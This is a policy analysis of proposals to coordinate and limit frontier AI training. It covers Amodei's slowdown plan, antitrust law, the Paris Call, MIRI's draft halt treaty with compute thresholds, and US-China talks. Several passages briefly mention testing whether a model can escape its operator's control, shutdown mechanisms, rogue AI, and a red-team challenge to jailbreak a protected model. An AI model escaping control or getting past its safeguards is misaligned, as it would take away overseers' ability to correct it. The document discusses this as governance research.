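Trager and colleagues start with states and let companies follow, whereas the plan Amodei published in September 2026 starts with companies. He argues that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors, and that developers must slow down, without halting training, so that safety work can keep pace.

Dario Amodei's first step is for every frontier company to host embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei regards this as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic immediately committed to it and asked governments to require it of the other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would match the commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam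 Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

In the next step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. After that, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", paying close attention to whether they could verify compliance. Amodei adds that the steps needn't happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others.

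The middle step, "Democratic Coordination", combines shared standards with joint limits on pace, and it is less international than its name suggests. Nearly all the frontier companies in democratic countries are American, so the agreement would mostly be between them and would need much less diplomacy. But some of those companies are unwilling. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed. If the others slowed down and Meta didn't, Meta would gain customers and frontier AI would keep advancing.

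### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Competition law is an obstacle even for willing companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Ford and General Motors agreed to hold back better engines for a year, drivers would pay the same price for worse cars. A judge could view an agreement between OpenAI and Google to hold back better models in much the same way.

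A good motive may not protect a pact between AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a case about a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument, holding that companies can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An AI company that defended a pact on the ground that racing is dangerous would have to overcome this precedent.

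The courts may soon have to address the question. On 18 September 2026, less than a week after reports of Altman's response to Amodei, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in a federal court in California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of agreeing to improve their products more slowly (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They want an injunction and damages of three times their losses. The alleged victims are people who pay for AI subscriptions (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

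The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, and contains no leaked documents. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations between companies would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Altman then said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. A day later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

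The case looks far from certain to succeed. American courts require evidence of an agreement, not just of companies behaving alike, and an executive who praises a rival's essay has not obviously promised anything. Lehane's remark is more awkward for the defendants because it describes joint work, although companies can work together on safety without agreeing to delay a product. But the suit already gives cautious company lawyers a reason to think that discussing release dates with a competitor might be unwise.

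Constantin points out that European companies can't ask for a waiver either. The EU stopped granting exemptions on request in 2004, and companies now generally judge for themselves whether an agreement does enough good to be legal. If they judge wrongly, they can face heavy fines.

Competition law usually lets companies share incident reports and testing methods, because each remains free to build and sell what it likes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel, or whether antitrust agencies should issue clearer guidance. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and argue that companies can hold properly structured safety talks without one.

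Hanley and Rao are right to be suspicious of a broad exemption, since companies allowed to agree on release dates could use the same meetings to protect their prices. The simplest remedy is for Congress to impose a 60-day wait on every developer, so that they would not need to agree on release dates themselves. A supervised exemption is also possible. In 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to let medical equipment suppliers coordinate under official supervision during the pandemic.

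### Should companies write the rules at all?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the plan even if it is legal. He believes that Amodei is sincere but notes that each proposal suits Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to demand of its rivals. He argues that embedded supervisors are effective in banking because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. Without that threat, he expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose the fraud at the energy company Enron.

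Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the companies paid the evaluators similar salaries, the evaluators' independence would be doubtful. If the evaluators earned a fifth as much, many would eventually apply for jobs at the companies they were checking.

Part of this objection doesn't apply, because Amodei did ask governments to make evaluators compulsory, and his November outline would require them by law. The point about pay is harder to answer. A legal mandate wouldn't close the pay gap, and bank examiners also earn less than bankers, but examiners have powers that the bank can't take away. An evaluator invited by a company has to worry about whether the company will renew the invitation.

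Other critics think the plan includes too few countries. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* responds to Amodei's June essay, but its argument also applies to the September plan. The institute argues that if frontier AI is as dangerous as he believes, governance can't be limited to one group of allies. It wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification, and the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to have a central part in setting the standards. It also wants a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

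The institute has a fair point about legitimacy, since an engineered pathogen would harm Kenya or Bangladesh as much as anyone. Amodei's approach could be faster, because a few companies could adopt common tests within months, while the UN's members include governments that would prefer no tests at all.

### What governments have agreed so far

States and companies have produced a long list of declarations since 2023. The table sets out the main ones.

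| Instrument | Participants | What it asks | Notable absentees | Enforcement | Kind of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima process (2023) | The G7, with a wider group of supporting countries | Developers follow a code on testing, security and incident reporting | China | None, though companies can publish progress reports | Shared principles |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first, later 20, including China's Zhipu | Publish a safety framework, and stop if risks exceed the company's own limits | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot | None | Shared principles, with limits that each company sets alone |
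| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Public bodies from nine countries and the EU at its founding | Compare and improve testing methods | China | No duties to enforce | Shared technical standards |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Signatories include the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | China, India, Brazil | Reports to a conference of member states | Shared principles in a binding treaty |
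| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | Assess the evidence and discuss it | None formally, though the United States opposed the panel | No duties to enforce | Groundwork for shared principles |
| Paris Call (9 November 2026) | Nine states and about ten companies | Common evaluations, incident alerts, means of shutting models down | United States, China, Google, Meta | None | Shared principles, with plans for technical standards |
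| Guterres's call (23 November 2026) | Addressed to all UN members | Agree on a framework for AI risks within a year | Nobody has signed anything yet | Proposes independent oversight | A request for principles and standards |
| Manchester Compact (proposed for 2027) | The G20, if its members agree | Human control, incident reporting, independent checks | Depends on the negotiations | Not settled | Shared principles |

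The list contains no mutual recognition and no joint limit on pace. The Seoul commitments come closest to a limit, since their signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set threshold. But each company chooses its own threshold and can raise it without anyone else's approval, and several missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their frameworks.

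The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the only treaty on the list. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council members, and still lacked them at the end of 2025. It exempts national security and most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would not cover most frontier training.

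The network of institutes has done the most practical work, because its members run tests together and compare the results. Governments have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety" but describes the shared technical work quite well.

The Paris Call contains the most about training. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to building ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". The word "recognized" could one day support mutual recognition, since an authority might recognise a standard from abroad. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a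 common format and to share information about serious incidents.

Other promises are less firm. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a formal mechanism for cooperation after incidents would help. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak.

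The list of signatories also varied between versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states and ten companies on 9 November. The Dutch government's list a day later had nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch text and the French government's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), both include "verification" among the areas where results are urgent, though this creates no duty. The Canadian version does not include the word.

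At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to build a broader framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the UN's new panel would give all countries "the same evidence to work from" and that the UN's dialogue would give each of them a voice (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

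The closing statement of the Barbados summit called for governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants proposed regional pools of chips that those countries could share. Many governments want access to AI at least as much as protection from it, so a framework that offered only restrictions would probably attract few of them.

### Britain's attempt at a wider agreement

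British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to bring the largest economies together when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) names permanent human control over AI systems as the core principle. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the proposed Manchester Compact would add human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

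The G20's one great advantage over the Paris Call is that the United States and China both belong to it. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), written for the think tank Chatham House, argues that the British effort needs both countries. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country can weaken the text until it sees no harm in signing. Neither can be relied on to sign even mild statements. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, China signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

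Britain could pursue a more modest but still useful goal, such as a common form for reporting incidents or a common method for testing whether a model can escape its operator's control. Neither would require a state to trust another's regulator or hold back its own companies, and either would help improve tests that aren't yet good enough to support a licence. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Until that changes, Japan would be unwise to rely on a British safety certificate, even if British officials are honest.

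Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. Waiting makes sense if Britain fears driving developers away, but it may hurt Burnham's case because Britain will be asking the United States and China to accept independent checks that no British law yet requires. Trager and colleagues assumed the opposite order, in which the leading states regulate first and then harmonise their rules.

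## Treaties that would limit training

Governments have not agreed on any joint limit on training, but researchers have drafted several. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above some amount of training compute. The thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, so the strictest is one ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. The proposals also differ on what should happen above the threshold. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for example, would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

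Scholefield and her co-authors recommend a conditional treaty that would let companies train frontier models as long as public inspectors found the risk acceptable. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose forbidding frontier training, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with today's methods would wipe out humanity.

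| | Conditional treaty | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A compute threshold that AI safety institutes set and revise | Supervision above 10^22 FLOP and prohibition above 10^24 |
| Duties | Developers admit auditors, and states pause models that pose unacceptable risks | States stop large training runs, gather AI chips at declared sites and ban some research |
| Institutions | National AI safety institutes, perhaps with international inspectors | An Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body |
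| Membership | Must include the United States and China | The United States and China lead, and nearly all other states should follow |
| End point | None set; a pause applies to one model at a time | Unlimited duration, until the world can develop superintelligence safely |

### Training under supervision

If a company in Paris planned a training run above the conditional treaty's threshold, accredited private auditors would check its security and risk management. During training, France's AI safety institute would test the model at intervals the institute had approved. Its staff would see at least some of the model's inner workings as well as its answers. The institute could also demand a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a set level. If the institute found the risk unacceptable, the French government would have to make the company pause.

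Scholefield and colleagues would ideally apply these rules to military models too, which Trager and colleagues' certification plan leaves out. They also would not exempt an international laboratory.

Much of this builds on existing practice. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and other dangerous industries already have security and governance audits that AI regulators could copy.

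A permit is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and these can't yet prove a model safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti, who points out that low scores are stronger evidence of safety than high scores are of danger. A model that can't answer hard questions about viruses probably can't help anyone make a weapon from one, but a model that answers them well may still be of little use to an amateur. Inspectors would therefore see many models that are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. Under the treaty, the institute would have to refuse a permit in such cases unless it was convinced that the risk was acceptable.

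A national institute might be lenient with its own country's developers. Other countries would find this hard to check, because an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, as Belfield's International AI Agency would.

Scher and colleagues reject supervised training because they think nobody, including a regulator, knows how to align a very advanced AI. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but no one can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. If that is right, inspectors could approve a dangerous run in good faith and discover the danger too late. The choice between the two treaties depends mostly on how likely inspectors are to make this mistake.

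### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

The draft contains three limits on compute:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs approval before it starts a training run.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, nobody may carry out further training on an existing model.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a new model.

The highest of these, a tenth of the EU's threshold, is also where Trager and colleagues would start requiring a licence. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a run of that size costs about a million dollars. Grok 4 used perhaps 500 times as much compute.

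For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit all its code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. A Brazilian university training a translation model with 10^23 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques from an approved list. The Technical Body could make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology.

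People could keep using models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and no government could recall the many that were open-weight. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is meant to stop developers from making existing models much stronger.

MIRI chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. It compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

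### Why the limit is 16 chips

Software is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so the agreement would work mainly by controlling hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be at a site the state had declared to the Technical Body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

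At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 of these chips deliver:

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second

An undeclared cluster of this size would need about two weeks (1.25 million seconds) to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. On either assumption, someone with such a cluster could pass the lowest limit but would find it impractical to reach the highest.

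The same sum for larger clusters, at 16-bit precision, gives:

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 145 days | 4 years |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 231 days |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours |

The middle column shows a gap in the draft. A group with 16 chips could post-train an open-weight frontier model past the limit in under five months, or in about ten weeks with 8-bit arithmetic. This would be illegal, but the group would not have to declare its chips. The operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips could break the main prohibition in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to be there already.

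The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if the chips work together on a task. This definition is meant to stop anyone from avoiding the rule by spreading 320 chips over 20 buildings, with 16 in each.

Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, and keep running existing models under supervision. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a declared site and use them remotely. The legal text gives states 120 days to find and gather every cluster above the limit, but an appendix allows two years for clusters with 16 to 100 chips, which is probably more realistic.

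### The ban on research

Limits on compute do little if researchers keep finding ways to train better models with less of it. The draft therefore restricts research into:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of training a model across many scattered sites, or of evading the thresholds
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips

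A division of the Technical Body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. States would have to stop their citizens from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

Restricting AI research is the most radical part of the proposal, and Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about it. Their main precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen worked it out independently. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could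 rule. A ban on publishing AI research would affect far more people, and it would often be hard to distinguish research that improves medical models from research that improves general ones.

### Who would decide, and in what order

The Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China. It would act only by consensus, and either country could veto any decision of the Technical Body. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

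Other states would have much less say. The Council could amend the agreement without their consent, so a state such as Brazil might sign one set of duties and later be bound by another. Scher and colleagues defend this on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and allows quick reactions. They expect other powerful states to negotiate for seats on the Council. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but few governments recognise it, so they suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its facilities.

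They don't expect governments to accept all of this at once, and sketch a hypothetical path in six stages. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They would also start tracking chips. Next, the two governments would exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems and data centres every year, and notify each other before large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate the limits and test ways to check them, and in the fourth the full agreement would take effect. The last two stages are solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

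The early stages would work equally well for the conditional treaty. Governments that can't agree whether to prohibit frontier training could start exchanging notifications and decide later how to use them.

### When the limits would be lifted

Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several signs of this, including several years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They would also want a globally monitored project to take over development. Because the Council needs consensus to raise a threshold, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

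*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and finds that drafting terms for ending a treaty is harder than it may seem. None of these treaties lists conditions under which it has done its job and ends. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave early.

Finke imagines governments raising the compute limit in steps as they meet agreed conditions. A good condition should, in descending order of importance, track the real danger, leave states enough freedom that they don't feel trapped, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. No condition does well on all four. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members extended its initial 25-year term indefinitely in 1995. But a time limit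 expires regardless of the risk, and companies could spend the final year preparing to race.

A government could instead wait for a period without serious AI incidents. Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident, and that a lack of incidents while the limits are in force doesn't show that larger models would be safe.

Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope tracks the danger best, but is difficult to turn into a clear test. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A treaty that relied on the original experiment might have raised the training limit too early.

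Finke therefore recommends that governments impose the limits before settling the conditions. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties hadn't accepted any by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

The weakness of Finke's plan is that the agreement would apparently expire if governments agreed on nothing, so one that wanted to resume training could reject every proposal and wait. Under MIRI's draft, the agreement would stay in force by default. That protects better against a government that would train recklessly, but it also means an obstructive government could block training permanently. States would probably sign Finke's version more readily and get less protection from it.

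The two plans also differ on withdrawal. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre took that long to build and members need time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. Scher and colleagues require 12 months, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The conditional treaty largely avoids the problem of lifting a general halt, because its inspectors judge each model separately.

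### Better algorithms

The most serious technical objection to any compute threshold is that it weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, the time until a developer could train an equally capable model with 10^24 FLOP is:

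log(5.8) / log(3) ≈ 1.6 years

Unless something slowed research, developers could train a model as good as Kimi K2.5 within MIRI's limit in the second half of 2027. The rule on clusters would weaken just as fast. After two years, two H100s could do slightly more than 16 can do now, and inspectors would eventually have to consider home computers.

Progress may be much faster than a factor of three per year. At that rate, the 86-fold saving in compute between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 would have taken four years instead of six months, though the figures are rough and copying may explain part of the saving. MIRI also thinks the recent trend is much faster than the older estimate. Single discoveries can matter a lot too. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

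MIRI responds to this problem with the ban on research. If, for illustration, the ban slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to 1.3, it would take almost seven years before a model like Kimi K2.5 could be trained under the limit. The Technical Body could also lower the thresholds as it learned more from the runs it supervised. This response is coherent, but it makes the whole agreement depend on the research ban, which is its least popular and least enforceable part. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on entirely new approaches to AI without attracting attention.

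The conditional treaty doesn't ban research, so its institutes would have to keep revising the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion to do so as often as every couple of months. A threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP after three years to cover the same level of capability. By MIRI's cost estimate, a training run of that size would cost less than half a million dollars. Many universities and small companies could afford one, and each would need auditors.

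### Gains after pretraining

Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement over whether a threshold should count the compute used for post-training and for answering questions, and they leave the decision to the institutes. Their treaty would work fairly well either way for models above the threshold, because auditors would test what those models can do.

MIRI's draft caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, but as written the cap applies to each run separately. Negotiators would need to add a rule, like California's, that counts successive runs together. The draft doesn't limit the compute used to operate a model, although the Technical Body would watch for new ways to get more capability from old models.

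Scher and colleagues left out limits on the use of existing models because, in August 2025, they judged that those models were not good enough at AI research to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once a model could substantially automate that research, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be more intrusive.

That judgement is now out of date. If Amodei is right that AI is speeding up its own development, a government that adopted the draft agreement unchanged would ban human researchers from improving AI while leaving in use the models best able to do the same work in secret. Supervising large data centres would help, since most of these models run there, but inspectors would have to look at what the models were working on. The agreement would also have to deal with open-weight models on smaller, undeclared clusters.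 These problems are a strong argument for starting early, as Scher and colleagues say, but they also mean that the 2025 draft is no longer enough.

### What the world would give up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would forgo useful abilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They try to limit these losses by letting people go on using today's models and letting companies build specialised systems for medicine or transport. But if a more capable general model would have helped to cure a disease in 2030, patients would have to wait longer for the cure.

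Their defence rests on the size of the danger. They write that many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that no other industry is allowed to impose a risk anywhere near that. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans. A long delay is a small sacrifice to someone who believes such figures, but an absurdly large one to someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000. The case for an agreement also depends on how far it would reduce the risk. A halt that merely moved training into secret laboratories would require nearly as much sacrifice and achieve much less.

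The conditional treaty would burden developers much less, because they would pay for audits but lose time only on models that failed them. It keeps most of the benefits if the tests work, but may do little to prevent a disaster if they don't.

A halt could also slow the safety research it is meant to make time for. Some researchers favour a slow, supervised build-up because they think that models somewhat stronger than today's could do much of the alignment research, and that people can learn more from experiments on stronger models. Scher and colleagues reply that a model capable enough to solve alignment may be too dangerous to trust. They concede that a slow build-up might work if companies were far more careful, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble. They also accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, although they want an agreement that could last longer.

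### The danger of abuse

An agency that can inspect data centres, read training data and track where AI researchers work could also help a government control its citizens. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict exports, and that narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several states would limit abuse.

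The comparison with a superintelligence is persuasive only if one is likely to arrive soon, and it doesn't remove the danger that the agreement itself creates. Control by several states would at first mean control by the United States and China, and China already censors what AI models may say. A Chinese inspector could refuse to approve an American university's model for political reasons, and an American inspector could do the same to a Chinese university's. The draft would be safer if it required inspectors to give written reasons and let developers appeal. Governments would more often abuse the conditional treaty by being lenient, because each would keep control over its own companies.

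### Giving up the lead

American critics can object that the leading country has the most to lose, and Scher and colleagues agree that their plan gives up the American technological lead. But they estimate that this lead is only about six months, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. The United States would also keep its existing models and its much larger stock of chips, though new American and Chinese models would face the same training limit.

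MIRI argues that a country outside the agreement would struggle to get the chips it needed to overtake the members. If the United States, China and their close partners all took part, an outsider would find it almost impossible to make competitive chips, and its existing stock would wear out or become obsolete. Members could also ban imports of its AI services and forbid their own researchers to work in that country. States that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer ones would get help with the costs.

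This answer is convincing for the next few years and for most countries. It gets weaker as algorithms improve, because an outsider would need fewer chips, and MIRI concedes that research abroad could eventually cancel out the coalition's hardware advantage. It also depends on both the United States and China taking part. If China stayed out, it could keep training on the chips it has and make more of its own, and the United States would have little reason to stop.

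## Whether the United States and China would agree

Neither treaty would achieve much without both the United States and China, and many people think those two will never sign one. This doubt is usually part of a wider argument that global coordination of AI training is impossible:

1. The main powers will not agree to limit training.
2. If they did agree, nobody could detect breaches.
3. States would cheat, and nobody would punish them.
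4. A treaty would come too slowly, because diplomacy takes years and AI models improve in months.

Any one of these four premises would rule out a treaty if it were completely true, so a defender of a treaty has to answer them all. "Impossible" can mean three things here. A limit is technically impossible if no inspector, however well equipped, could tell whether a state was keeping it. It is politically impossible now if the people in office would refuse it. It is impossible to agree on in time if governments might accept it, but only after someone has built the systems it was meant to prevent.

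An agreement that looks politically impossible can become possible within a few years. In September 1961 the Soviet Union ended a pause in nuclear testing that had lasted almost three years, and a test ban looked hopeless. In August 1963 it signed one with the United States and Britain, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

### Who thinks so, and in what sense

President Trump doesn't want an agreement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his talks with Chinese President Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). In November he again opposed global rules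 at a summit in Shenzhen, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Trump's refusal is enough to rule out a binding treaty while he is in office, but it isn't evidence that a treaty would fail if one were signed. He doesn't reject all international verification, since in 2025 he offered to lead an effort to use AI to enforce the ban on biological weapons.

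David Sacks, an investor whom Trump made his AI adviser in 2025, has warned that heavy regulation in the United States would let China overtake it. In June 2025 he said Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. This is a good argument against one country restraining itself alone. But it assumes that China would not hold back too, so it would be much weaker if inspectors could show that China was holding back.

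Amodei has partly changed his mind about slowing AI development. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he wanted developers to slow down and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", as ABC News reported. He still rejects a halt. Later that month he suggested to the UN Security Council that governments start with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to check each other's commitments, followed by a global alert system.

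Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University, thinks that a formal agreement "may be near impossible" but that the two leaders "do not need to go that far". In her view, they only have to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. That may well be enough for an exchange of warnings, but it is not enough for a cap on compute, which companies would have to obey at some cost.

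The researchers who draft treaties mostly make a technical claim. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce a limit on training if the two governments wanted one, but they don't expect either government to accept it now. They and Samm Sacks could therefore both be right. The important disagreement is whether anything will change the two governments' minds soon enough, and the best evidence is what those governments have done so far.

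### The talks before September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the talks ended with no joint statement and no date for another round.

In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. It required little of them, since neither seems to have planned to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no means of checking compliance. Even so, the one-sentence commitment came about half a year after an American official publicly asked China for such a statement in May.

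The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai nevertheless called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, was much less optimistic. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), it expected future meetings to manage tensions and limit risks without resolving any core conflict.

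### What they agreed in September

On 20 September 2026, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's Commerce Ministry then announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI "under the trade consultation mechanism" (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). It was the first only under that mechanism, because the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva two years earlier.

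The White House's national security staff and the State Department led the American side of the AI talks in Geneva, and China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. In 2026 the work has gone to the officials who negotiate tariffs. They meet often and their leaders listen to them, which is an advantage. But a dispute over soybeans or rare earths could now hold up talks on AI, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

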